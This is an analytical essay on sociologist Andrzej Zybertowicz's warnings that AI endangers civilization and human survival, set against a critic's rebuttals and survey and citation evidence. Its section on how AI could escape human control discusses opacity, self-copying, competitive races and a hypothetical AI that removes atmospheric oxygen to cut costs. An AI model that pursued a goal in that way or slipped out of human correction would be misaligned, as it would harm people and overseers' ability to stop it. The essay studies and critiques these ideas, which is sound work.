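# Andrzej Zybertowicz's warnings that AI threatens civilization and human survival

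## Who Zybertowicz is and how he came to warn about AI

Andrzej Zybertowicz, born in Bydgoszcz in 1954, is a Polish sociologist at Nicolaus Copernicus University in Toruń. He has advised two Polish presidents, Lech Kaczyński and Andrzej Duda, and he writes for the conservative weekly *Sieci*. In books, lectures and columns he argues that digital technology has already damaged societies' ability to understand their own problems, that artificial intelligence (AI) may slip out of human control, and that the most likely futures are bad, with the worst of them ending in human extinction.

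Zybertowicz had been warning about technology in general for years before AI became his main subject. He first warned of a threat to civilization and later of a threat to human survival. These claims need different evidence. A civilizational threat endangers the institutions, relationships and culture of human societies, even if the species survives. An existential threat could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Either could result from loss of control, a state in which humans can no longer correct, restrain or stop AI systems.

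Zybertowicz defines superintelligence in his book *AI Eksploracja* ("AI Exploration", 2024) as a level of AI that exceeds human intelligence in all domains, including creativity, decision-making and "general wisdom", and that can learn and develop by itself until it reasons at levels humans cannot reach. He adds that it is so far only a theoretical concept. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the word in much the same way in the 1990s, also including general wisdom. In *Etyka biznesu wobec rozwoju nowoczesnych technologii*, the cultural scholar Wiesław Banach (2025) quotes Zybertowicz's definition in full and treats the term as a synonym for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that could solve any intellectual problem a person set it. Elsewhere in *AI Eksploracja*, Zybertowicz names the two as separate levels.

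### Career and public posts

Zybertowicz studied history in Toruń and Poznań and has worked at the university in Toruń since 1977. He took a doctorate in historical methodology in 1985 and a habilitation (the Polish post-doctoral degree) in sociology in 1997, according to *Andrzej Zybertowicz*, a 2017 speaker biography from the Cybersec Forum. He directed the university's Institute of Sociology from 1998 to 2006 and set up a postgraduate programme in the sociology of internal security in 2006.

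Zybertowicz first encountered the security services as someone they watched. *Dane osoby z katalogu osób "rozpracowywanych"*, an entry in the catalogue of IPN, the state institute that keeps the communist-era police files, places him in a surveillance case that a department of the Toruń police took over in June 1981. The main target was a Solidarity activist, and the police noted Zybertowicz, then a university assistant, as someone who took part in discussions.

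He moved into government after the Kaczyński brothers came to power in 2005. According to Warsaw Security Forum's undated biography, *Andrzej Zybertowicz*, he advised the commission that vetted the military intelligence services in 2006 and 2007, then served as chief security adviser to Prime Minister Jarosław Kaczyński from July to November 2007. He then advised President Lech Kaczyński on security, starting in January 2008 according to Cybersec Forum, and led the energy security team in the president's chancellery in 2009 and 2010. The 2017 biography lists the 2008 post as current, which cannot be right because Lech Kaczyński died in April 2010. Someone probably copied the line from an older text.

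Zybertowicz was a "social adviser", which in Polish usage means an unpaid one, to Andrzej Duda, president from August 2015 to August 2025. Dziennik.pl's *prof. Andrzej Zybertowicz*, the news site's running list of its articles about him, lists him as a presidential adviser in December 2016 and again in September 2024. It is unclear whether he kept the role until Duda left office or has advised anyone in government since. Descriptions of him often add that he advised the head of the National Security Bureau, the office that supports the president on defence and security. Neither forum lists that post, and its dates are uncertain.

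Zybertowicz knows from the inside how states handle information and how slowly they act on it, and he has published books and papers on intelligence services, though neither biography records any training in computer science. IPN (2024) billed him as an expert on new technologies when it announced a broadcast interview with him that December, but his expertise is in how technologies affect societies. He relies on other people's work to judge what AI systems can do or might come to do.

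### From "cyber" to AI

By 2017 he had co-written *Samobójstwo Oświecenia?* ("The Suicide of the Enlightenment?"), whose subtitle describes neuroscience and new technologies as devastating the human world. In June 2020 he proposed a moratorium on the acceleration of technology as a whole.

The fullest statement of this older position is *Cyber kontra real. Cywilizacja w techno-pułapce* ("Cyber versus Real: Civilization in a Techno-Trap"), which Nowa Konfederacja published in 2022. In this 344-page book, the sociologist Jarema Piekutowski, a moderate enthusiast for technology, interviews Zybertowicz and argues back. The media scholar Klaudia Rosińska (2023) goes through its ten chapters in *Wojna, której nie widać?*. The first nine cover the technological revolution, work, the human being, political polarization, the state, the world, security, war and hope, and the last is called "Real versus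 Cyber".

Judging by those titles, AI has no chapter of its own. It comes up under other subjects, such as work, where the two men argue about automation and a guaranteed basic income. Zybertowicz fears that people would get the money but lose a source of dignity, and Piekutowski answers that a great many people dislike their jobs and draw no dignity from them. Rosińska also reports the worry that developers increasingly lack full control over technologies such as AI, and quotes a remark about someone using AI to start an irresponsible war. But most of what she describes concerns social media, surveillance, screen addiction, loneliness, the business model of the large technology companies and Russian disinformation. Zybertowicz even partly blames the West's failure to restrain Vladimir Putin before the invasion of Ukraine on a poisoned "infosphere", his word for the information environment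 in which people form their beliefs.

The book describes a danger to civilization. Liberal democracy declines, people think and feel less well, and, in Rosińska's summary, the race among technology companies leads towards the fall of human civilization. She reports no argument that AI might kill everyone. The 344-page book may well mention that possibility somewhere, but Rosińska, a careful reader, evidently did not see it as the book's message.

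OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, too late to influence a book published that year. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter in which it asked all AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Zybertowicz had proposed a moratorium three years earlier and presumably welcomed the letter, though his response that spring is hard to document.

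By June 2024 at the latest, Zybertowicz was telling audiences that AI threatens human survival. The evidence comes from an opponent, Maciej Michalewski, who heads a company that sells recruitment software and describes himself as a techno-optimist. *AI: Humanity's Doom or Salvation?* (Michalewski, 2024) responds point by point to a recorded lecture by Zybertowicz. The twenty or so statements it attributes to him include the claims that AI could eliminate humanity and that at least 10% of researchers see a serious risk of this. He may have made the claim about survival before this lecture.

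The point appeared the same year in *AI Eksploracja*, a book from the Warsaw publisher Zona Zero. It again takes the form of questions and answers, but this time Katarzyna Zybertowicz asks the questions. She also signs columns with him, so she is more of a collaborator than Piekutowski, who had been a sparring partner. The whole book is now about AI. It defines basic terms, including superintelligence and techno-enthusiasm, which Andrzej Zybertowicz describes as a far-reaching and usually unreflective consent to bringing one new technology after another into social life as tools of progress. It also discusses emergence, the appearance in AI systems of abilities that their builders did not design.

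In a passage quoted by Banach, Zybertowicz argues that AI will probably prove to be the most powerful technology humans have made, more powerful even than nuclear weapons. Since people rightly treat weapons of mass destruction as a global existential risk, he reasons, they should treat AI as one all the more. He says explicitly that AI could become this powerful without reaching AGI or superintelligence, so his argument does not depend on a machine that nobody has built. However, the step from "more powerful" to "more dangerous" needs an argument, since a technology can be powerful without being destructive in the way a bomb is.

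Zybertowicz gives both warnings in his later texts. *Czym jest i będzie XXI wiek w dziedzinie nowych technologii*, an undated essay for the weekly of the Catholic-conservative magazine *Teologia Polityczna*, presents scenarios that start in 2025. In one possible future, uncontrolled AI completely eliminates humanity or dehumanizes it to a far-reaching degree. By dehumanization he means a change so deep that people live on without autonomy, empathy or real relationships. He writes that he is worried and irritated, perhaps less by the thought that the human world will be eliminated than by the thought that it will lose every trace of human flavour. Permanent dehumanization would count as an existential threat under the definition above, even with billions of people alive.

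Two *Sieci* columns from September 2026 show Zybertowicz making both his older argument about digital technology and his later one about survival. On 6 September, in *Wszyscy głupi jesteśmy!* ("We Are All Stupid!"), Zybertowicz (2026) complained that the more information people absorb in fragments from the internet, with TikTok the leading example, the less they understand the world. He added that AI does not support mental work, and that a digital revolution meant to even out people's chances in practice strengthens old divisions. Apart from the mention of AI, this could have come from the 2022 book. Three weeks later, in *Cyfrowa dżuma* ("Digital Plague"), Zybertowicz and Zybertowicz (2026) wrote that the greatest threat is a technological race without sufficient safeguards, and that one must keep repeating this to the point of boredom. They also observed that AI, unlike the plague, is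 a human product.

### How far the sources can be trusted

The essay and the columns are the best evidence of what Zybertowicz thinks, because he wrote them himself and chose the emphasis. The two books are the next best evidence. Both are edited conversations, so the questioner had some influence on the topics. Rosińska and Banach quote the books extensively and with page numbers, so the wording is dependable, but their choice of quotations is less so. Banach, who writes about business ethics, cites *AI Eksploracja* to support a worry he already shares, without testing its claims.

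Michalewski's article needs to be read with more caution, because he chose the professor's statements in order to refute them and says he reproduces them "more or less accurately". Two of the statements can be checked. He reports that Zybertowicz called techno-enthusiasm the most dangerous ideology and spoke of a structural poisoning of the infosphere, and both phrases appear almost word for word in the 2022 book. This is a fair reason to believe the rest in outline, but not to rely on the exact wording, especially for a claim as short as the one about eliminating humanity, which Michalewski reports without a probability, date or mechanism. Zybertowicz replied to the article, and the two continued the argument on X.

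The weakest source is a local newspaper's report of a lecture in Skierniewice, a town in central Poland, in March 2025. Anna Wójcik-Brzezińska's *Prof. Zybertowicz w Skierniewicach* (2025) conveys the range of the talk well enough: the decline of science, the loosening of ties between generations, and children growing up on TikTok and computer games. But she does not clearly separate her own comments from his. For instance, she mentions that 80% of researchers use ChatGPT every day, but does not make clear whether the figure is his or hers, or where it came from.

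### Sceptic, pessimist or realist

In 2021 Zybertowicz called himself a "techno-realist". *Cyber kontra real. Cywilizacja w techno-pułapce*, a dialogue published by Teologia Polityczna in 2022, was promoted as a clash between a "technosceptic" and a moderate techno-enthusiast. Michalewski counts Zybertowicz among the "techno-pessimists", who he believes would slow down cures for disease and hunger out of fear.

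Rosińska thinks Zybertowicz's technoscepticism is only apparent. At the end of her review, she points to his closing chapter, "Real versus Cyber", where he puts his hope in conscience. He describes conscience as a small diagnostic and warning device built into the human mind, which signals when a person is doing wrong. In his view, it may be confused or asleep at present, but it can be woken and could then help people see why they need to slow technology down. Rosińska questions whether someone can be called a technosceptic if he believes that people's conscience gives technology a chance of serving them well. She would rather call him an enthusiast for human beings, and wonders whether he is too enthusiastic about them.

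This reading is perceptive, but it does not quite refute the label. Someone can trust people's conscience and still deeply distrust the technology they are building now and the companies that build it. Rosińska does show that Zybertowicz's distrust is conditional, and other evidence supports this. In the 2022 book he counts Poland's digital public services among the country's successes and remarks that Germans are surprised by them. In Skierniewice, if Wójcik-Brzezińska quotes him correctly, he said that AI could be a tool of emancipation, provided that people first regain power over the algorithms.

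"Techno-realist" suits that position better than "technosceptic", although it is more flattering and implies that his picture of reality is accurate. He objects to the speed of development and to who controls it. His condition is hard to meet because, by his own account, the digital revolution has weakened the moral and intellectual abilities people would need to do so.

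## Why he thinks society can no longer steer technology

Zybertowicz's case against AI begins with smartphones and social media, which in his view had done their damage before AI arrived. He never sets the argument out formally, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Digital tools degrade the infosphere.
2. A society with a degraded infosphere misreads its problems.
3. A society that misreads its problems cannot solve them.
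4. AI is one of these problems, and an unusually hard one, so society cannot govern it.

The degradation has a commercial cause. Social media companies earn more the longer people sit in front of advertisements, so their algorithms favour whatever holds attention, and scandalous or false messages hold it better than calm, factual ones. Wójcik-Brzezińska reports this explanation from the Skierniewice lecture, and Rosińska quotes a very similar one from the 2022 book. Rosińska also mentions his stories about politicians so overloaded by the internet that they cannot take in what experts tell them.

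In his essay on the 21st century, Zybertowicz argues that information technologies have degraded the infosphere so far that civilization can no longer adequately recognize or solve its own problems. He calls the ability to recognize long-term problems correctly "civilizational diagnosis." People expected digital tools to improve communication, speed up science, reduce inequality and ease social tensions, but he thinks the tools have done exactly the opposite.

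He ranks the cognitive harm above the others because it is "meta-level". Damage to thinking affects how people deal with pollution, wars and epidemics alike, and it also makes the damage harder to notice. He therefore claims that the digital revolution is the first great upheaval that actively hinders people from recognizing its nature and long-term consequences. People living through the industrial revolution did not understand it well either, but steam engines did not interfere with their attempts to study it, whereas people today will probably use a phone to find out what phones do to society.

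He thinks AI makes this worse. Zybertowicz and Zybertowicz (2026) warned in an August column, *Transhumanistyczne lalki, czyli kapitulacja* ("Transhumanist Dolls, or Capitulation"), that people no longer use AI only to relieve their memory, but also hand it their decisions and, with them, their fate.

### The most dangerous ideology

When the interviewer in Skierniewice called AI an enormous advance for civilization, Zybertowicz objected that the advance was only technological. A new technology can let people do new things without necessarily improving civilization. The distinction is sound, since nerve gas was also a technological advance. He accepts that AI can help with medical diagnosis or energy transmission, but he believes that the digital revolution as a whole has done more harm than good. To support that comparison, he mostly lists the harms.

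Techno-enthusiasts, he says, do not make this distinction. In the 2022 book, he ranks their belief as the most dangerous ideology because it encourages stories that weaken critical reflection on technology. He had made the same charge in an earlier interview with the Polish Press Agency (PAP), published in English by Science in Poland as *Techno-enthusiasm is probably the most dangerous of modern ideologies, says sociologist* (2021). He argued there that enthusiasts speed up processes that may take away their own freedom and jobs, and that they forget anyone can turn a digital technology against its users, for example by exploiting the sensitive data that people let mobile apps collect.

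In the same interview he drew on four Western writers, including the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Robert Skidelsky. He took from Harari the idea that a caste society could emerge, with billions of people immersed in infotainment on their phones while a small group of "cyber-lords" controls the technology and gains ever more wealth and influence. He used Skidelsky's argument to answer the common reassurance that new technology creates new jobs. Skidelsky argued that old jobs disappear before new ones appear, and that unrest in the meantime can destabilize a society. Zybertowicz expected the middle class to suffer first, because software would take over most office work. He thought the protests could exceed those of the Luddites, who destroyed textile machines in the 19th century.

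Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, calls the assumption that suitable technology can solve any problem "technological solutionism". Zybertowicz saw this assumption spreading during the Covid-19 pandemic. He said people praised remote work and online shopping but overlooked that the mobility that came with the digital revolution had helped the virus spread, and that algorithms had amplified fear and conspiracy theories. He adopted the American lawyer Frank Pasquale's rules that robots should support human work without displacing it, that nobody should pass bots off as people, and that bots should identify themselves as machines.

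Zybertowicz's claim that techno-enthusiasm is the most dangerous ideology is still hard to defend, because ideologies of conquest have killed millions of people and techno-enthusiasm has so far done nothing comparable. He ranks it first because he thinks it stops people from noticing danger. Michalewski disputes this. He asks how techno-enthusiasts prevent Zybertowicz or anyone else from examining anything, and points out that Meta and X have released models that anyone can download and analyse. That rebuts a charge of censorship, but Zybertowicz's complaint is that hardly anyone with power listens to the analysis.

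### From feeds to institutions

The argument is weakest in its step from bad information to bad government. Pasquale identified a problem and proposed rules to address it despite the supposedly poisoned infosphere. Zybertowicz called the rules reasonable, but added that even a good solution needs a group with an interest in carrying it out. If powerful groups do not want the rules, the obstacle is their interests, and clearer thinking will not remove it. The September 2026 column by Zybertowicz and Zybertowicz appeared under a heading about a world of global interests and games in which any tactic is allowed, and the players in such a game may understand it perfectly well.

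His example of the West's failure to restrain Putin has the same difficulty. He argues that individuals who saw the situation clearly could not build a consensus. But Rosińska reports that he gives three causes for the failure: foreign agents and corruption, economic ties, and poor thinking and communication. Only the last has much to do with feeds, and he does not estimate how much it contributed. Confusion and vested interests may well reinforce each other, since a distracted public puts little pressure on lobbyists. To show that institutions have become worse at diagnosis, though, he would need to compare their judgement now with their judgement before the internet. As a former adviser, he can credibly report that politicians are distracted, but politicians were ignoring experts long before smartphones existed.

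Michalewski compares the present with the past and reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that the Church and the dictatorships of Hitler and Stalin poisoned public knowledge far more destructively, because they responded with violence when people tried to correct it and often killed those who spoke out. Today's poisoning takes place under free speech, which he thinks guarantees that people can quickly neutralize harmful information with corrections.

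History counts against Zybertowicz's word "first", because Stalin's revolution also hindered people from recognizing its nature, using prisons to do so. But Michalewski's word "guarantees" is much too strong. Free speech lets people publish corrections without ensuring that anyone reads them, and Zybertowicz's complaint is that the algorithms favour the more exciting falsehood.

### Who can still make the diagnosis

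If digital technology has damaged everyone's thinking, it has presumably damaged Zybertowicz's too. In his column "We Are All Stupid!", he insists that he means everyone, and that he is not talking about the age-old ignorance that ancient philosophers described. In the essay, however, he writes that although civilization has lost the ability to diagnose itself at the level of institutions, a few people can still sketch the diagnosis.

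This is consistent, just as a doctor can recognize an epidemic while the health ministry denies it. The exception also fits an earlier interview, *Ideologia liberalna wpadła w pułapkę utopijności* ("Liberal Ideology Has Fallen into the Trap of Utopianism"), in which Zybertowicz and Domarecki discussed the exhaustion of liberal democracy. Zybertowicz suggested that perhaps most people either lack the genetic endowment for self-reflective thinking or live in settings that do not reward it. If so, the internet cannot have taken from most people an ability they never had, and any loss must be mainly in institutions and the minority who run or advise them.

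But he does not explain how to recognize the clear-sighted few. Michalewski could claim to be one of them, but so could anyone with unfounded theories. Zybertowicz was more modest in the conversation with Domarecki, where he feared that researchers lacked the tools to decide whether liberal democracy was in crisis or in its twilight. He knew of no tested model for telling a crisis that a system can survive from one that breaks it apart. In the essay he states the loss of civilizational diagnosis as a fact, without saying what tools have since allowed him to establish it. Readers can judge him only by the claims they can check, and the best one to check is his claim about science.

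### Is science decaying?

Zybertowicz told the newspaper in Skierniewice that the digital revolution is degrading science through information overload, falling quality and *punktoza*, Polish academic slang for chasing publication points. He cited research in *Nature* showing that the number of breakthrough discoveries has been falling for 50 years.

He almost certainly meant the work of Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, who analysed 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million American patents from 1976 to 2010, then repeated the main analysis on another 20 million papers. They used the CD index, which measures whether later researchers who cite a work still bother to cite the older works it built on. Let F be the number of later works that cite only the work in question, B the number that cite both it and its predecessors,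 and R the number that cite only the predecessors. Then

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R).

A score of 1 means the work has entirely displaced its predecessors, and −1 means it has consolidated them. Five years after publication, Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA scored 0.62. A Nobel-winning paper by Kohn and Sham, who built on existing theorems to calculate the structure of electrons, scored −0.22. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. The average for drug and medical technology patents fell from 0.38 in 1980 to 0.03 in 2010.

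Even at face value, these results do not support what Zybertowicz said. Park and colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive works stayed nearly constant while the total grew enormously, so only the share of breakthroughs fell. The decline was also steepest in the early decades, before most scientists had computers or smartphones. The researchers doubted that falling quality was the cause, because the decline also appears in leading journals and among Nobel-winning discoveries.

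Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) dispute this finding in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*. They noticed that a software bug had hidden 972,161 papers with a score of exactly 1 from a chart in the original study. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, so a single later citation gives it the maximum score. When they sampled 100 such papers and 100 such patents, 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references in the original documents. These gaps are more common in older records. When they removed the works with a score of 1, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

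Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that a fifth of the critics' dataset was not research and included 456 *For Dummies* guides. They reran the critics' statistical model, which adjusts for works without references, and still found that the disruptiveness of papers fell by 0.082. They compare this fall to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel winner's. It is only about a fifth of the raw falls they reported in 2023, although the model also adjusts for other factors.

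*Nature* published the criticism and a reply on 12 August 2026. By then, the critics' title had been softened to the claim that data errors "can partially drive" the decline. Their university, VUB in Brussels, still announced that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, while INSEAD, the business school where Park works, announced that the decline remains large.

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects 105 studies, most of which report a decline, including some that don't use citations. Three of its five authors also wrote the original paper, and many of the studies share the same index and databases, so the count overstates how independent the evidence is. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026) objects to the index itself. In another team's data, the index ranks Iraq and Nigeria as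 the most disruptive countries in science. Some decline in the index is probably real, but it is smaller than the 2023 headlines suggested, and its meaning is uncertain.

The way the dispute unfolded gives Zybertowicz's argument some support. According to VUB, the critics submitted their objections in 2023 and waited almost three years for publication. Meanwhile, other scientists cited the original paper more than 1,000 times, and Flemish officials drew on it for innovation policy. Institutions may therefore have acted on a poor diagnosis, and free speech did not bring a quick correction. But the causes were incomplete databases and a slow journal, and Zybertowicz repeated the finding a year after the critics had posted their objections.

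### Discoveries by AI

In the same March 2025 interview, Zybertowicz said that no AI model had yet made a scientific discovery on its own. That remark is now out of date. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about the limits of efficient computation. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. A month later, an AI system at the startup Physical Superintelligence proved a long-open conjecture in quantum computing on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider (2026) in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*.

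These proofs count against the idea that discovery is dwindling, but they make his worry about human understanding more pressing. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. This is a strong example of technological progress without civilizational progress.

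Yet the committee, itself an institution, recognized the problem and acted on it. Authors may submit at most five papers, and an author must explain each one on video. Human experts have also worked through the quantum computing proof and understood it, as Aaronson reported in November. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions that month, while the two previous editions had drawn about 800, so experts will struggle to give every paper that much attention.

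## How he argues that AI could escape human control

Zybertowicz argues that AI could escape human control because it will exceed human cognitive abilities, nobody can inspect its workings, it can copy itself and reaches into every part of social life, and its goals may conflict with human needs. He also argues that competition keeps its makers from adding adequate safeguards. The points about superior ability and competition appear in his own texts and interviews. The points about opacity and copying, and the main example of conflicting goals, come from the lecture that Michalewski paraphrased in 2024.

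### Abler, opaque and easy to copy

In the Skierniewice interview, as Wójcik-Brzezińska printed it, Zybertowicz said that the risk of losing control of AI grows exponentially once AI exceeds human cognitive abilities, and he put the chance of getting through that phase without catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. He gives no quantity to plot, so "exponentially" can only mean "very fast" here. Some specialists share the underlying idea. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, holds that the smarter AI becomes, the harder people will find it to control, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nikt nie wie, co się wydarzy* (2026). People need some idea of what a system will do next to control it, and they are bad at predicting one that can out-think them.

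Michalewski accepts that AI may overtake people and looks forward to it, because a superintelligence could make discoveries beyond the reach of the human mind. But he says that Zybertowicz's pessimism assumes someone will build a superintelligence. This claim is wrong about *AI Eksploracja* at least, because the argument there does not depend on a superintelligence.

In the lecture, Zybertowicz called AI systems black boxes. A modern model is a network of billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training, and its builders can trace only a little of how those numbers produce a particular answer. Michalewski replies that human brains are black boxes too, that AI may one day help people understand both, and that an intelligence can be safe or dangerous whether or not anyone can see inside it. The last point is correct but does little to answer Zybertowicz, because builders who can't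 see inside a system have to judge it by its behaviour, and good behaviour in a test does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. People can get along without seeing inside one another's brains because they have thousands of years of experience with human motives, and because one person can do little without the cooperation of others. Neither reason applies to a new kind of system that can run in thousands of copies.

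Zybertowicz also reportedly claimed that no technology other than AI can replicate itself. This is false. Michalewski points to the viruses, bacteria and fungi that laboratories cultivate, and simple computer worms have copied themselves between machines since the 1980s. But the comparison with microbes supports Zybertowicz's warning more than it weakens it. Laboratories keep dangerous microbes behind airlocks because they replicate, and do not give them to anyone who asks, but Michalewski welcomes AI models that anyone can download. He could have objected instead that a large AI model needs many specialized chips to run, so it cannot spread as freely as a bacterium.

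He is also right that manufacturing, transport, energy and money permeate all layers of social life, just as digital technology does. For the question of control, though, whether digital technology is unique matters less than how much people would lose by switching it off. Zybertowicz was already worried about this in July 2023, when he argued in an interview for Radio Wnet's *The Political Periscope* that people should approach AI with more caution because they would have nowhere to run from its global spread.

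### The oxygen example

In one example from the lecture, someone asks an AI how to reduce the maintenance costs of its own infrastructure. The AI concludes that one way is to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, because the equipment would then corrode more slowly, but this would also destroy human civilization.

The AI in this story ranks plans by how much money they save, so it doesn't mark down a plan that suffocates everyone. It is neither malicious nor stupid. Whoever gave it the instruction about costs didn't mention breathing, because they took for granted that people want to go on breathing. Specialists call this a badly specified goal. A rule about oxygen would fix only this one case, because people take countless other things for granted, and a more capable system can find more ways to reach its target that nobody thought to rule out. Zybertowicz makes the same point more abstractly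 in his essay on the 21st century. In his worst scenario, AI optimizes systems by eliminating "inefficient" human elements, and it may wipe out the human species through processes that consume too much energy or other resources.

The oxygen example is weak as a prediction. The atmosphere holds about a million billion tonnes of oxygen, and burning all the world's known reserves of fossil fuel would use up less than 3% of it. Filling server halls with nitrogen or using better paint would be cheaper. The example also moves from an AI answering a question to an AI acting on its answer. If the AI only recommended removing the oxygen, people could refuse. To carry out the plan, it would need industrial power on a planetary scale and years in which nobody could stop it. The example therefore assumes that humans have already lost control, so it cannot explain how they would lose it.

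### Would a higher intelligence protect people?

Michalewski expects a superior AI to be well disposed towards living things. He argues that humans, the most intelligent species, have driven only a relatively negligible number of others to extinction, and he thinks a more advanced intelligence would understand the value of life even better. He also argues that information is AI's only "nourishment" and that a diverse world produces more of it than a uniform one, so an independent AI would naturally want life in its various forms, including human minds, to flourish.

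Bostrom's orthogonality thesis contradicts the idea that greater intelligence brings better aims. He proposed in 2012, and again in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at predicting what will happen and working out how to get what one wants. A system could understand that people value rainforests and still not care, just as a fraudster knows that pensioners value their savings but steals them anyway. The thesis concerns only what is possible, so it does not show that a superintelligence would have bad goals, and some philosophers believe that a sufficiently rational being would recognize moral truths and act on them. But Michalewski is asking people to rely on AI's goodwill, and he needs a stronger reason for that than an assumption that seems logical to him.

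The orthogonality thesis does not refute his information argument, because the argument appeals to the AI's own interest. But the fact that engineers train models on data does not mean that the models crave it. An AI that did crave information might also record everything in the rainforest and then use the land for something else.

The history of other species also weakens Michalewski's argument more than he admits. He says they died out through human irresponsibility and thoughtlessness, and that nobody set out to eradicate them. Humanity dies out in the same way in the oxygen example. He mainly blames excessive hunting, but people now threaten more species by clearing land for farms than by hunting, which is even closer to the oxygen example. He also mentions that people look after dogs. But pigs are about as clever as dogs and fare much worse, and even a well-kept dog cannot correct or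 restrain its owner. Humans in the dog's position would have lost control of AI and would be hoping that it treated them well.

### The 10% risk and the aircraft

According to Michalewski, Zybertowicz said that at least 10% of researchers see a serious risk that AI will eliminate humans. He then said that aircraft manufacturers would not release a model with a 10% risk of catastrophe. The first figure is a share of researchers and the second is a probability, so either Zybertowicz or Michalewski has probably misstated a well-known statistic.

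In 2022 the American research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. It contacted about 4,300 of them, and 738 responded. One question asked how likely it was that human inability to control future advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. Only 162 people answered that question, and their median answer was 10%.

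In March 2023, Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin illustrated the result with a comparison in the *New York Times*. They asked readers whether they would board an aircraft if half the engineers who built it said there was a 10% chance it would crash and kill everyone on board. Zybertowicz may have found the comparison there, since he had drawn on Harari before, but by 2024 it had spread widely.

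AI Impacts and its collaborators repeated the survey in late 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. The median answer to the question about control was again 10%, while the median for a more general question about extinction or disempowerment from AI was 5%. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The phrase "No fewer than 10% of researchers" was therefore correct but greatly understated the share.

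Michalewski rightly doubts that anyone calculated the 10%. Aircraft engineers base their figures on tested parts and millions of past flights. The AI researchers were guessing about systems that did not yet exist and that most of them would not help build. More than four in five of the people invited did not respond to either survey. The comparison also omits the harm caused by waiting. A passenger who stays at home misses a holiday, whereas Michalewski believes that slower progress in AI means more children dying of diseases that AI might have helped cure.

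In other respects, the comparison understates the danger. Someone afraid of flying can take the train, but nobody can opt out of a technology that endangers the whole species. Michalewski calls the risk incalculable, and an aviation authority would not certify an aircraft if its manufacturer said the same about it.

### Safeguards and the race

Michalewski calls the oxygen example absurd because it ignores the safeguards that, in his view, humanity always adds to risky technologies. He cites the Manhattan Project, whose scientists analysed the dangers of a nuclear test and judged them acceptable, and the strict containment of viruses and bacteria in laboratories. The bomb is a strange example because physicists could use known physics to calculate whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and he has just said that nobody can do such a calculation for AI. He also says that people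 stopped using chemical weapons because shifting weather made the gas hard to control. That means they gave up a weapon that did not work very well, whereas AI works well enough that companies and armies want more of it.

He also argues that people have always found ways to keep systemic risks from annihilating humanity. That is true, but it doesn't show that they always will, because nobody would be alive to report a failure.

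Michalewski's best point concerns biological weapons. Someone at the lecture asked Zybertowicz twice why he was so pessimistic about controlling AI when humanity manages to control these weapons. By Michalewski's account, Zybertowicz answered about chemical weapons, which are easier to control because poison gas does not multiply. A good answer would have been that the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention that bans them, and that the convention still has no inspectors. Control of these weapons is looser than it looks, even though hardly anyone can make money from germ warfare.

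Money and rivalry are central to Zybertowicz's premise about competition. Michalewski trusts the instinct of self-preservation, which he says makes people more careful as the danger grows. That instinct works well at the edge of a cliff, but an AI company that spends an extra six months testing a model bears the whole cost of the delay, while the danger to humanity shrinks only a little because its rivals carry on. Each company can therefore have good reasons to hurry even if all of them would prefer a slower pace for everyone. Zybertowicz writes that AI is a hard problem partly because nobody knows what it may evolve into or how to stop the current digital arms race. In 2020, according to Dziennik.pl, he compared the world to a car speeding along a winding road, but the race is a better comparison because the driver of a single car can brake.

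In the lecture, Zybertowicz said the talented young engineers at the AI company DeepMind had too little social experience to realize that they were playing with matches in a powder magazine. Michalewski concedes much of this when he answers that engineers should be free to concentrate on research, while managers and governments should prevent catastrophes by providing secure laboratories and procedures. He says he does not advocate zero oversight and wants development to be safe and as fast as possible, but a race pushes managers to choose speed whenever the two conflict. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis has called for an international body to regulate AI.

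By September 2026, Zybertowicz ranked the race first among the dangers. Zybertowicz and Zybertowicz open "Digital Plague" with *A Distant Mirror*, Barbara Tuchman's history of the 14th century. They quote her on the Black Death, which killed a third of the people between India and Iceland from 1348 to 1350, and praise the book as a study of how societies react to crises. They are intrigued by the analogy between the plague and a possible shock from poorly controlled AI development.

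The analogy with the Black Death fits his warning about civilization better than his warning about extinction, because two-thirds of the population survived and Europe recovered. The columnists themselves point out that the analogy is limited because AI is a human product. Governments and companies can decide not to build a dangerous system, a choice medieval towns did not have with the plague. In principle this makes the danger easier to avoid, but in practice AI has investors backing it.

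### Where the argument comes from

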